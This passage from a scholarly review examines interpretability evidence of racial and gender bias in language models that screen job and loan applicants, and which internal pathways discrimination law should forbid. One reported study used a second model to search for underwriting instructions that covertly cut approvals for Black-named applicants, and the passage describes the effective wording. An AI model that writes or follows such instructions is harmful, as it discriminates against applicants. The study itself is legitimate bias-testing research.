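The subspace was also less general than Nguyen and Tan expected. One they found using admissions prompts reduced bias in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, but when they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, averaging made Gemma reject nearly every applicant. When the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of a name, averaging reduced the bias score, but so did averaging the entire layer, which suggests that little of the reduction was specific to the race subspace.

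In that last test, which stated race outright, Gemma admitted 57% of Black applicants and 18.75% of white ones before any intervention, even though the same model had favored white names. An auditor who changed only the name would therefore have reported discrimination against a different group than an auditor who changed only the stated race.

### Equal decisions and unequal internals

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved nearly the same share of each group, 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

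The researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for Black names and those for white names at each layer. This difference grew through the network but almost vanished in the final layer. To test whether it could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activations for a sample of applications. Adding it at 40 times its natural size in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of the 32 approvals for white names into refusals. Subtracting it from the activations for approved applications with Black names had little effect, and neither adding nor subtracting it turned many refusals into approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, the method worked best on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1 8B, it produced incoherent output rather than reliable reversals.

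The strength of the steering limits what we can conclude from this result. The natural difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 changes them by about 40% of their size, more than any ordinary change of name would. Size alone does not explain the asymmetry, since equally strong steering in the opposite direction had little effect. But, as with steering generally, the result does not show that the direction affected these applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann also steered with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. Those differences were already much smaller, so the comparison may partly reflect the strength of the steering.

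Their experiments with ordinary text are more worrying. They had a second model search for underwriting instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without openly asking for discrimination. The most effective instructions told Gemma to consider whether an applicant's overall presentation, including the name, resembled that of successful past borrowers. On new applications, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Another set of instructions never mentioned names and told Gemma to look for careers and neighborhoods like those of the lender's most stable customers. With these, it approved 15.6% of applicants with white names and 7.8% of those with Black names. A lender could write similar instructions without thinking about race. The search did not always succeed, and its weakest result was a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

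Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, but could not find a specific feature for race. An auditor who looked only for such a feature might have concluded that the model did not encode race.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied a more specific mediator, the model's representation of a person's expertise. They compared activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by self-described beginners, and used the difference as an expertise direction. As one would hope, activations were further along this direction when people asked about their own profession than when they asked about someone else's.

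Adding only a demographic label to a question also changed the score, in ways that varied by model. Gemma-2 2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating the person's occupation generally reduced the differences by race and gender, though the paper is not entirely consistent about how strong those differences were.

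For hiring, Fuentes and Mueller reused the 111 IT résumés from Karvonen and Marks and steered along the expertise direction.

| Model | Hired after steering towards "novice" | Hired without steering | Hired after steering towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Expertise scores differed by race and gender in this task too, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Oddly, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

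Together, the two findings do not show that race affects hiring through perceived competence, for the same reason as in the example of the hiker and the boulder. The demographic shifts may be too small to change a decision, or something else in the model may cancel them. Patching only the expertise value between two versions of a résumé would measure this pathway, but Fuentes and Mueller do not report that test.

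### Color words and writing style

A model's output may harm a group even when the model is not treating the input as racial. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 70B to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model with no bias would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The pre-trained model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%. But when Sun and colleagues asked the models directly whether they agreed with such associations, alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.13%.

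To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task in the smaller Llama 3 8B and patched them into a prompt asking whether a hidden word referred to race or color. With the patch, the aligned model favored "color" almost exactly as much as when the original prompt was explicitly about colors, while the pre-trained model slightly favored "race". They infer that the aligned model did not recognize the question as racial, so its safety training had no effect.

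They tested this by making the 8B model more aware of race. Inserting activations from a phrase that was clearly about race lowered the rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%. Some of the fine-tuned versions also became worse at following instructions and failed to give an answer in about 17% of responses on another test.

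Sun and colleagues' results are weak evidence about hiring or lending. They count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, but associating the color black with a revolver differs from rejecting a Black applicant. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model produced the anti-Black pairing only 38.5% of the time. The more useful finding for an auditor is that a model can fail to represent race and still produce output that disadvantages a racial group.

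Writing style is a more realistic example. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles that imitated people of different ages, places, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev (a model that returns probabilities instead of text) then decided whether the consumer should receive money, a non-monetary remedy or nothing. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them on 1,000 new complaints.

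Complaints written in styles associated with older, better educated and higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in monetary awards was under half a percentage point. In GPT-4o-mini, the gaps by education and status were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar and politeness rather than the content of the complaint. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, than to style.

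Individual decisions were less stable than these averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Most of the variation in Jev's scores came from which model rewrote the complaint and how that model phrased it, and only a small part came from the writer's apparent background. Some rewrites altered facts (one automated checker flagged 3.3% and another 11.7%), but decisions remained about as unstable after Priest excluded the flagged versions.

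Given this instability, when changing a name reverses a single decision, the cause may be the applicant's race or simply the model's sensitivity to small changes in the text. The 22 mortgage pairs whose outcomes differed made up 1.5% of the total and split almost evenly between the groups, as one would expect if the model were reacting to small changes in the text. To distinguish the two causes, an auditor should also swap names within the same race and reword the application without changing what it suggests about the applicant.

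Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. GPT-4o-mini's own gaps by education and status fell by 94% and 87%, but two of Jev's three gaps reversed direction. Individual decisions did not become detectably more stable. The study did not vary race or sex. Of the traits it varied, discrimination law most clearly protects age.

### Which groups the models favored

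| Study | How the prompt conveyed the group | Direction of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Name and pronoun, or college | Favored Black applicants and women |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated outright | Favored women and Black candidates, disfavored disabled ones |
| Nguyen and Tan, Gemma | Name | Favored white and Asian applicants |
| Nguyen and Tan, Gemma | Stated outright | Strongly disfavored white applicants |
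| Nguyen and Tan, LLaMA | Name | Favored Asian and Latino applicants |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | No significant gap |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Name | No significant gap |
| Priest | Writing style | Slightly favored older, college-educated and higher-status styles |

The conflict between studies over race is narrower than it first appears. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, white applicants fared worst with LLaMA, which fits the larger studies. Only Gemma 2B clearly favored white applicants over Black ones, and only when it had to infer race from a name. The way a prompt conveys race does not fully explain the conflict, because Karvonen and Marks also used names and found that bigger models favored Black applicants over white ones.

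Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing race from the model's activations, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by making race more prominent. Both approaches could be right for their own tasks. In résumé screening, the race directions apparently caused the bias, so removing them helped. In the word pairings, the aligned model treated "black" as a color, so there was little representation of race to remove. Neither team tested whether removing race from a résumé screener would make it worse at avoiding subtler racial associations.

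Studies also disagree about whether a representation of race found with one kind of prompt will work with another. Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred from invented scenarios to real résumés, but Nguyen and Tan's subspace failed when the prompt's layout changed. Karvonen and Marks adjusted one direction per attribute at every layer and word, while Nguyen and Tan altered hundreds of dimensions at a single layer and word. The models also differed in size, so it is unclear which difference led to the conflicting results.

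All the successful interventions on activations used open-weight models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Evidence about GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini is limited to their inputs and outputs. The prompts were artificial to varying degrees. Karvonen and Marks used real résumés but no detailed job descriptions, while the mortgage applications consisted of six short fields. Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts on which their models showed racial bias in order to study its mechanism. The gaps they found are therefore not estimates of how much bias an applicant would typically face.

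## Which internal pathways should count as impermissible

An auditor who finds that a model encodes race, or that race changed some of its decisions, still needs a rule for deciding whether the employer did anything wrong. Discrimination law suggests at least five:

1. The representation rule forbids any internal representation of a protected attribute.
2. The use rule forbids decisions that causally depend on such a representation.
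3. The proxy rule forbids features whose usefulness comes from their link to the attribute.
4. The justified-pathway rule forbids any pathway from the attribute to the decision that does not pass through a factor relevant to the job or to creditworthiness.
5. The outcome rule ignores pathways and compares only the results for each group.

### The legal idea behind each rule

The representation rule resembles laws that limit what a decision-maker may find out. American employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer, and a 2023 EU directive forbids employers to ask applicants about their past pay. An employer can obey those laws by not asking, but a model that reads résumés will usually infer an applicant's sex even if nobody wants it to. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, accept that nobody can guarantee that an organization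 with detailed data will be unable to infer sensitive facts. They ask only that its systems "simulate ignorance" of those facts, either by not inferring them or by not letting the inferences affect decisions.

An algorithm can also do harm when it really does lack relevant information. *Counterfactual fairness* discusses an Italian court case about a food-delivery company whose algorithm ranked riders and took points off those who missed shifts. The company had made exceptions for accidents at work and faults in its own platform. The court concluded that the algorithm's failure to account for certain other reasons for absence was a deliberate choice, not a technical limitation.

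The use rule corresponds to disparate treatment. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, also by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), turns the rule into a definition. A program uses a protected attribute by proxy if some intermediate step in its calculation is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the output. The step must predict the attribute and be predicted by it. Suppose a bank lends only in two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black. An applicant's postcode reveals her probable race, but the bank's decision depends only on whether her postcode is one of the two, which does not predict race. Under this definition, the bank has information about race but does not use race by proxy.

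The proxy rule adopts Prince and Schwarcz's account of proxies. Fagan gives the example of a bank that predicts defaults from changes of last name and the number of joint accounts, which are useful only because they reveal who is divorced. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that the rule would allow, which judges applicants' qualifications from their vocabulary. Their example assumes that education tends to weaken religious belief, so the model disadvantages religious applicants, but vocabulary is useful because it reveals education, not religion.

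The justified-pathway rule borrows the defense of business necessity from disparate impact law and applies it to each pathway, much as Kilbertus and colleagues do with resolving variables. Taken literally, the rule would allow a model to infer that an applicant is a woman, estimate her commitment to work from her sex, and score her on that estimate. Commitment is relevant to the job, but the estimate is a stereotype. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar practice in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex even though sex helps to predict claims. The rule should therefore also prohibit the model from estimating the relevant factor from the protected attribute.

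The outcome rule also comes from disparate impact law, but leaves out the employer's chance to justify a gap. Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, make the best case for focusing on outcomes. They argue that human thought was the original black box, and that disparate impact law developed to judge opaque decisions by their consequences. Algorithms are easier to test than managers because a plaintiff can run an algorithm on a whole population, then again with altered inputs. An outcome rule may also require employers to give up little accuracy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others. A regulator could tell a lender to choose a model with a smaller gap without knowing how any of the models works.

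### Six hard cases

The table applies each rule literally. The answers under the proxy rule are for a model that infers the attribute from some feature of the application, such as a name.

| Case | Representation rule | Use rule | Proxy rule | Justified-pathway rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race encoded but unused | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Race used in two ways that cancel out | Forbids | Forbids if any individual's decision changes | Probably forbids | Forbids | Allows |
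| Dialect lowers the score, with no representation of race | Allows | Allows | Depends on why dialect is useful | Forbids unless the job requires a particular dialect | Forbids if the gap is large |
| Career gap reflects both maternity and lost experience | Forbids if the model infers maternity | Allows unless the model penalizes women more | Forbids in part | Allows only the part due to lost experience | Forbids if the gap is large |
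| Disability read in order to grant an accommodation | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Attribute used to correct a known bias | Forbids | Forbids | Probably forbids | Allows if the scores become more accurate | Allows |

Only the representation rule would prohibit the first case, which describes many real models. Fuentes and Mueller found that demographic labels shifted models' representations of a person's expertise even where hiring rates did not differ. A model that encodes race might start using it. The mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann tested approved nearly equal shares of Black and white applicants until new instructions produced a large gap. That risk is a reason to test a system again whenever its instructions change, rather than to ban the representation as a precaution, which would outlaw almost every language model.

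The outcome rule does worst when two uses of race cancel out. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that disguises its preference for white borrowers by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one. Suppose it approves only the keen applicants from white postcodes and only the indifferent ones from Black postcodes. If half of each group is keen, the approval rates are equal, yet no keen applicant from a Black postcode gets a loan. The use rule detects this because it applies to individuals. But if the two effects cancel exactly for every applicant, race changes nobody's score, and it is hard to say who has a complaint.

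Dialect illustrates the main weakness of the use rule. A model might mark down the grammar of African American English without representing the writer as Black. The use rule would not prohibit this, though the applicant would be harmed just as much. Under the justified-pathway rule, the penalty would be permissible only if the job required standard English, which it might for a copy editor but probably not for a warehouse worker.

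The penalty for a career gap needs to be split into two parts. In the accountant's case, removing the gap added six points to the man's version of the résumé and might have added ten to the woman's. If so, the use rule forbids the extra four-point penalty on the woman, and the employer then has to show that 18 months of lost experience justify the other six points.

A rule cannot simply prohibit using an attribute such as disability, because employers may need to know about a disability to accommodate it. According to Kelly-Lyth, EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for a disabled person only once they know about that person's disability. She cites the EEOC's example of software that predicts performance in typical working conditions. Such software may misjudge someone who would do well in a quieter room, and it could not adjust for the disability without information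 about it. But the same information can also hurt applicants. Wang and colleagues found that aligned models penalized disabled candidates. A sensible rule would allow a pathway from disability to extra time on a test but forbid one that leads directly to a lower score.

No single rule gives a good answer in every row. The most reasonable combination is probably the use rule, with an exception for accommodations, supplemented by the justified-pathway rule for traits such as dialect and career gaps. This roughly follows the law's division between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Since American federal agencies have abandoned disparate impact, much depends on whether the use rule accurately describes disparate treatment.

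### The comparison with a human recruiter

The main argument for the use rule compares a model with a person:

1. If a recruiter infers an applicant's race from her résumé and lowers her score because of it, the employer is liable for discrimination.
2. A model can do the same thing, by encoding her probable race from the same clues and lowering her score because of it.
3. Whether a person or a piece of software carried out these steps should make no difference to the employer's liability.
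4. The employer should therefore be liable for the model's decision as well.

The opening premise is fairly secure. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains that disparate treatment covers statistical generalizations as well as personal preferences, so the recruiter need not dislike anyone. The recruiter also need not be told the applicant's race. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) criticizes several machine-learning papers for assuming that a system cannot commit disparate treatment if it never receives the protected attribute. It argues that denying that the systems it examined, which worked from photographs, could commit disparate treatment would be like denying that anyone can discriminate based on appearance.

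The premise about the model is more doubtful, because an internal representation may not be much like a belief. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) proposes that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards her protected characteristic as a reason to do so. A model may not regard anything as a reason, but a representation can play part of the same role if it responds to evidence about a person's race and then lowers her score.

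An auditor can test how closely an internal representation of race plays the role of a belief. A recruiter who believes that an applicant is Black holds the same belief whether the evidence was a name or a college, and however the résumé is laid out. Karvonen and Marks's race directions were derived from names but still worked when only a college suggested race, so they resemble a belief in this respect. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace is less like a belief, because it stopped working properly when the same facts appeared as a bulleted list.

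A model may not need beliefs to discriminate directly, since British law treats unconscious bias as direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth argues that a model has acquired an equivalent bias if it learned to prefer one group's traits because past managers unfairly favored that group. Such a bias can be hard to tell from a real indicator of merit. In her example, slow speech and active verbs predict high sales, but only because the firm's clients prefer men and men tend to talk that way. The model is then predicting whom the clients will like, and under EU law an employer can't treat people worse merely because its clients would prefer someone else.

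The comparison also assumes that what researchers call a "race direction" represents race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) examined three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the models spread information about race and ethnicity across many internal features. Depending on the model, these features emphasized geography, language, culture or history. If a direction mostly encodes whether someone comes from West Africa, a model that uses it to lower applicants' scores may be discriminating by national origin, which Title VII also covers, but the employer might have a defense if the direction encodes whether someone speaks French.

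*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) tested a label more directly. In each of two Gemma models, it identified the internal feature that best predicted whether hospital records listed a patient as Black or white. The feature responded to references to African American ethnicity. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random Black patient's notes above a random white patient's, was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, where 0.5 is chance. An expert who treated the feature as a record of each patient's race would therefore often be mistaken. The label could still be correct, because many notes may contain no clue to the patient's race. Steering with such features also changed how often a model predicted that a patient would be belligerent, so a feature can affect predictions even if it identifies patients' race poorly.

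A defender of the use rule can reply that human ideas of race also combine geography, language and culture. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that race itself partly consists of such things. The reply is persuasive when people would recognize the mixture as racial. An auditor can check this by changing one element at a time, for example by adding fluent French to a white applicant's résumé and seeing whether activation along the "race" direction changes.

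Intent is the greatest obstacle in American law. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that only humans can have intent, so it is "highly contestable" to equate disparate treatment with an algorithm's use of a protected attribute. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, agrees that machines have no discriminatory motives and adds that even a perfectly transparent machine would not reveal its purpose. He nevertheless thinks the law needs only to stop employers from using the fact that a machine made the decision as a defense. That change would preserve disparate impact claims, but it would not supply the intent that a disparate treatment claim requires.

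Kelly-Lyth thinks European law avoids this problem. If an employer's paper form deducted five points from anyone who had attended a girls' school, the employer would be liable whatever the person adding up the scores was thinking. She argues that the same should apply to an algorithm. EU directives say that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" without saying who must not discriminate, whereas Australian law requires a "person" to have discriminated. The comparison with a paper form is imperfect, though, because somebody wrote the deduction into the form, while a model may have learned a rule that nobody chose.

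Sargeant (2026), in *From Estimation to Discrimination*, suggests looking for human responsibility in the design choices within machine-learning systems. She wants the law to give those choices more weight, instead of treating the systems as black boxes or judging them by their outputs alone. An employer made such a choice if it trained its model on ratings it knew to be biased, or kept using a race pathway after an auditor had pointed it out. For an employer that knew nothing, the comparison with a recruiter is a good argument for changing American law, but probably doesn't describe the law accurately as it stands. In the UK and the EU, a claimant could reasonably make that comparison in court today.

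### Who decides which mediators are legitimate

The justified-pathway rule depends on a list of acceptable factors, which no algorithm can supply. Datta and colleagues leave this to a "normative judgment oracle", meaning the people who decide whether a particular use of a proxy is appropriate. In American employment law, the test is business necessity. The employer gives a reason for its practice and must prove that the practice is job-related, and a court decides whether it has succeeded. Legislatures can overrule both the employer and the court, as the EU did with past pay.

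In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the US Supreme Court was not satisfied with a study meant to validate an employer's tests against job performance, which relied on supervisors' vague rankings of their workers. The same problem arises when an employer defends a hiring model by showing that it predicts managers' reviews, since the managers may be biased. Kelly-Lyth thinks courts could require employers to explain why the features a model relies on are appropriate. Kim and Eisler expect that a company unable to interpret its own model will struggle to prove business necessity.

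There is also dispute over how much a business must need something for it to count as a necessity. Fagan describes one view on which any policy that raises profits could qualify, since unprofitable firms eventually fail. On another view, a competitive firm can often survive a modest cost. The choice could decide many cases. If dropping a feature would make a lender's predictions slightly worse, the feature is necessary on the first view but may not be on the second.

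The statute applies the defense to employment practices, not to patterns of activations. To use it in a pathway audit, an employer would have to name the factor, show that the job requires it, and show that the pattern measures it. The last requirement matters for Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction. Expertise is a legitimate reason to hire someone, but an employer should not be able to excuse the effect of a demographic label because it passed through a direction called "expertise".

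### Past pay and other tainted mediators

Some mediators are relevant to the job and also carry the effects of earlier discrimination. Suppose the accountant's last employer paid her $54,000 and a man in a similar post $60,000, and that $4,000 of the difference reflected his greater experience and $2,000 was sex discrimination. The screening model adds half a point for every $1,000 of previous pay, so the difference lowers her score by three points, exactly the amount by which she missed the cutoff of 60.

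If the rule blocks the whole pathway through past pay, the accountant gets her three points back and reaches 60. If it blocks only the part due to her old employer's discrimination, she gets one point back and reaches 58, which is still too low for an interview. If it accepts past pay as a legitimate factor, she stays at 57. To block only the discriminatory part, the new employer would have to work out how much the old one had discriminated, and it is unlikely to have the records.

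*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that basing a new salary on an old one could be indirect discrimination in an industry with a gender pay gap, because it perpetuates the gap. The EU's ban on asking about pay history is a simple solution, and employers lose little from it if they can measure experience directly. But experience can have a similar problem. The accountant's old employer may have given the best assignments to men, and women who take time off for children gain less experience for reasons that have little to do with their ability.

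Nearly every qualification has a history like this if you trace it back far enough. Nachbar notes that the test-score gap in *Griggs* came from the inferior education Black workers had received in segregated schools, which had little to do with Duke Power's business. Weerts and colleagues observe that under EU law, differences in education can justify a selection procedure even when past discrimination partly caused those differences.

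One workable approach is to distinguish a skill from a sign of that skill. An accountant has to be able to do accounts, so an employer may require that ability even if discrimination helps explain why some applicants lack it. Past pay is useful only as evidence of something else, so an employer should have to use a measure less tainted by discrimination where one exists. This distinction doesn't settle how to treat a skill the employer could easily teach, such as using a particular software package.

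### Whether removing a race direction treats people by race

If an auditor finds an impermissible pathway, removing it may itself be unlawful. Karvonen and Marks's method moves every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along a race or sex direction. The accountant's score would rise from 57 to 59, and a matched man's would fall from 61 to 59. Because the cutoff is 60, he would lose his interview and she still would not get one.

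The man could argue that the employer took two points from him because of his sex. Someone used data labeled by sex to find the direction, chose to remove it because of its effect on men and women, and applied a correction whose size and sign depend on how strongly the model codes each résumé as male or female. The employer could reply that it applied one formula to everyone, and that the man had scored 61 only because the model gave him two points for being a man. On that view, the edit works like covering the names on résumés.

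Scholars disagree about whether the original model was neutral before it was corrected. Weerts and colleagues argue that it is often a mistake to assume so, and that many corrections prevent discrimination rather than grant a preference. They cite the Dutch dating app Breeze, whose developers asked whether they could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights answered that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

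American courts might be less accommodating. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had far outscored Black ones and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued for disparate treatment and won in the U.S. Supreme Court, five to four. The Court held that an employer may not discriminate intentionally to avoid disparate impact liability unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. It also cited a 1991 amendment to Title VII that forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex.

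*Ricci* leaves more room for changes an employer makes in advance. The Court said that Title VII does not stop employers from considering, before they give a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) points out that the Court had no objection to the test designer's efforts to reduce bias, which included oversampling minority firefighters when analyzing the job. The New Haven candidates had also studied for months for a particular exam, whereas applicants whose résumés go through a screening model have rarely relied on one version of it.

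Nachbar divides any correction into two decisions: rejecting the old model and adopting a replacement. Courts should rarely object to the rejection, because it affects everyone alike and future applicants seldom have a right to any particular method. Adopting a replacement is riskier. He thinks choosing a new model in order to produce a particular racial balance would be disparate treatment, though the employer may hope for that balance. He admits nobody knows how many models an employer can reject before the rejections start to look like a deliberate search for it.

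Nachbar's position is hard to reconcile with disparate impact law's preference for equally effective alternatives with less impact, because an employer can hardly identify such alternatives without comparing the results of different models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to make these comparisons. Removing a race direction may be easier to defend than Nachbar's account suggests, because the employer can say that it wanted to stop race from affecting scores, whatever the resulting racial balance. One way to test whether the employer is sincere is to ask whether it would have kept the edit if selection rates had stayed the same.

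*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) strengthens the case against race-conscious corrections. The US Supreme Court struck down admissions programs that gave some applicants an advantage because of their race. Fagan explains the reasoning that, when places are limited, an advantage for one applicant disadvantages another. The Court also warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", which could apply to a correction that uses a model's prediction of an applicant's race instead of the race the applicant reported.

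*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* replies that the case concerned a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, whereas a company looking for a better model gives no individual a tip. It concedes that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. It also says that the Court relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which does not apply directly to private companies. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Harvard is also private, and the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through a statute that covers recipients of federal money and uses language similar to Title VII's.

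The Court allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life. Fagan's example is a Native American student who gained courage from overcoming discrimination. If a university removed race from a model's activations at every word, the model might no longer process her essay correctly, and she could lose credit that the Court permits.

The legal risk therefore depends on what the employer changes and when:

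| Change | Use of race or sex | Likely position in American employment law |
|---|---|---|
| Removing biased data before training | To identify the bias | Least risky |
| Choosing between equally accurate models before deployment | In comparing group results | Probably lawful, but riskier if the aim is a fixed balance |
| Removing a direction during every applicant's run | As the model infers it | Unsettled |
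| Adding points to some applicants' finished scores | For each individual | Unlawful for employment tests |
| Discarding results after applicants have received them | In comparing group results | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence |

Removing a direction is hard to classify because the employer chooses the formula in advance but applies it while the model processes each applicant. The employer can argue that it has not adjusted a score, because no score exists until the calculation finishes. Its argument would be stronger if it had tested the edit before deployment and could show that the edit removed an effect of race without creating a new one. Nguyen and Tan's averaging method would not meet that standard, since it replaced a gap in favor of white names with a smaller one in favor of Black names.

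European law distinguishes preventing discrimination from positive action, meaning measures to help disadvantaged groups. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a German employer that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man because women were underrepresented at that pay grade. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer would still consider reasons specific to an individual man. A model that has to select men and women at equal rates looks much like the automatic preference in *Kalanke*. Weerts and colleagues also doubt that judges could easily say whether a woman who scores 0.90 and a man who scores 0.92 are equally qualified. If removing a sex direction from a model only prevents discrimination, the employer does not have to meet the conditions for positive action, but it would still have to show that the direction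 had been lowering women's scores because of their sex.

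## Mechanistic evidence in court

Whichever pathways the law should forbid, an American plaintiff has to prove that one of them affected her, and she needs different evidence at each stage of the lawsuit. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, illustrates this. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes it as the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms in AI screening software. Workday sells employers a platform for collecting and screening job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer rejected him.

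### Pleading a claim without seeing the model

A complaint only has to state facts that make the claim plausible. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She found it plausible that Workday's tools were rejecting him because of a protected trait, given the number and timing of the rejections and the alleged bias in the training data. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin also found it plausible that the tools could detect his race and age, since his résumé listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995. In Tschantz's terms, those details have the capacity to act as proxies, but Mobley did not yet have to prove that the tools used them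 that way.

An applicant can therefore file a complaint without mechanistic evidence, which hardly any applicant could get. Published research on other models can help. Lin counted academic work on biased algorithms in Mobley's favor, along with Amazon's abandoned résumé screener. Newer experiments would support some of Mobley's claims better than others. Wang and colleagues found that aligned language models penalized disabled candidates but favored Black candidates over white ones. Karvonen and Marks found the same racial bias in such models. Workday could cite that finding, though its tools may have little in common with the models tested.

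Workday argued that it was a software vendor, not an employer. Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. By contrast, a spreadsheet program that an employer used to filter out everyone over 40 would play no part in deciding whom to hire. At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew what the tool did. Lin observed that it seemed nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent. The ruling also helps plaintiffs in practice, because they can demand records and software from Workday as a party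 to the case.

Lin rejected Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, being aware of a policy's effects on a group is not enough to show intent. Lin's reason was narrower than the one Swisher implies, which is that an algorithm has no intent. She said Mobley could ask to add the claims back if discovery revealed evidence of discriminatory intent.

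Swisher also summarizes two other lawsuits about proxies. In *Huskey v. State Farm* (2023), homeowners alleged that State Farm's claims-processing algorithms had produced statistically significant racial disparities, and the judge let a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. The complaint in *Harper v. Sirius XM*, from August 2025, alleges that the company's hiring software relied on colleges, employment history and zip codes, which correlate with race, and disproportionately excluded African American applicants. Harper is also suing under section 1981, which requires intentional discrimination. A list of correlated inputs will do little to prove intent, and Mobley's section 1981 claim failed for lack of it.

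In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software screens out people using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal reports that she also allowed claims under California law on behalf of applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology evaluates only qualifications. A pathway finding could help show whether an employment gap lowered an applicant's score because the model inferred that she had been ill or because she had less recent experience.

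### What an expert needs from discovery

In discovery, each side can demand documents and data from the other. An expert who wants to trace one decision needs more than a copy of the model.

| Material | Purpose | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A log showing that the model scored the applicant | To connect her to the model | The vendor may not have kept one |
| The weights of the version that scored her | To patch its activations | Trade secrecy or a later update |
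| The employer's settings and cutoff | To reproduce the decision | Each customer may choose its own |
| Her application as the model received it | To run the model again | Deletion or objections about privacy |
| Any random numbers the model used | To repeat the same run | Companies have little reason to store them |
| Records of what the recruiter did next | To show that the score mattered | Employers hold them, not the vendor |

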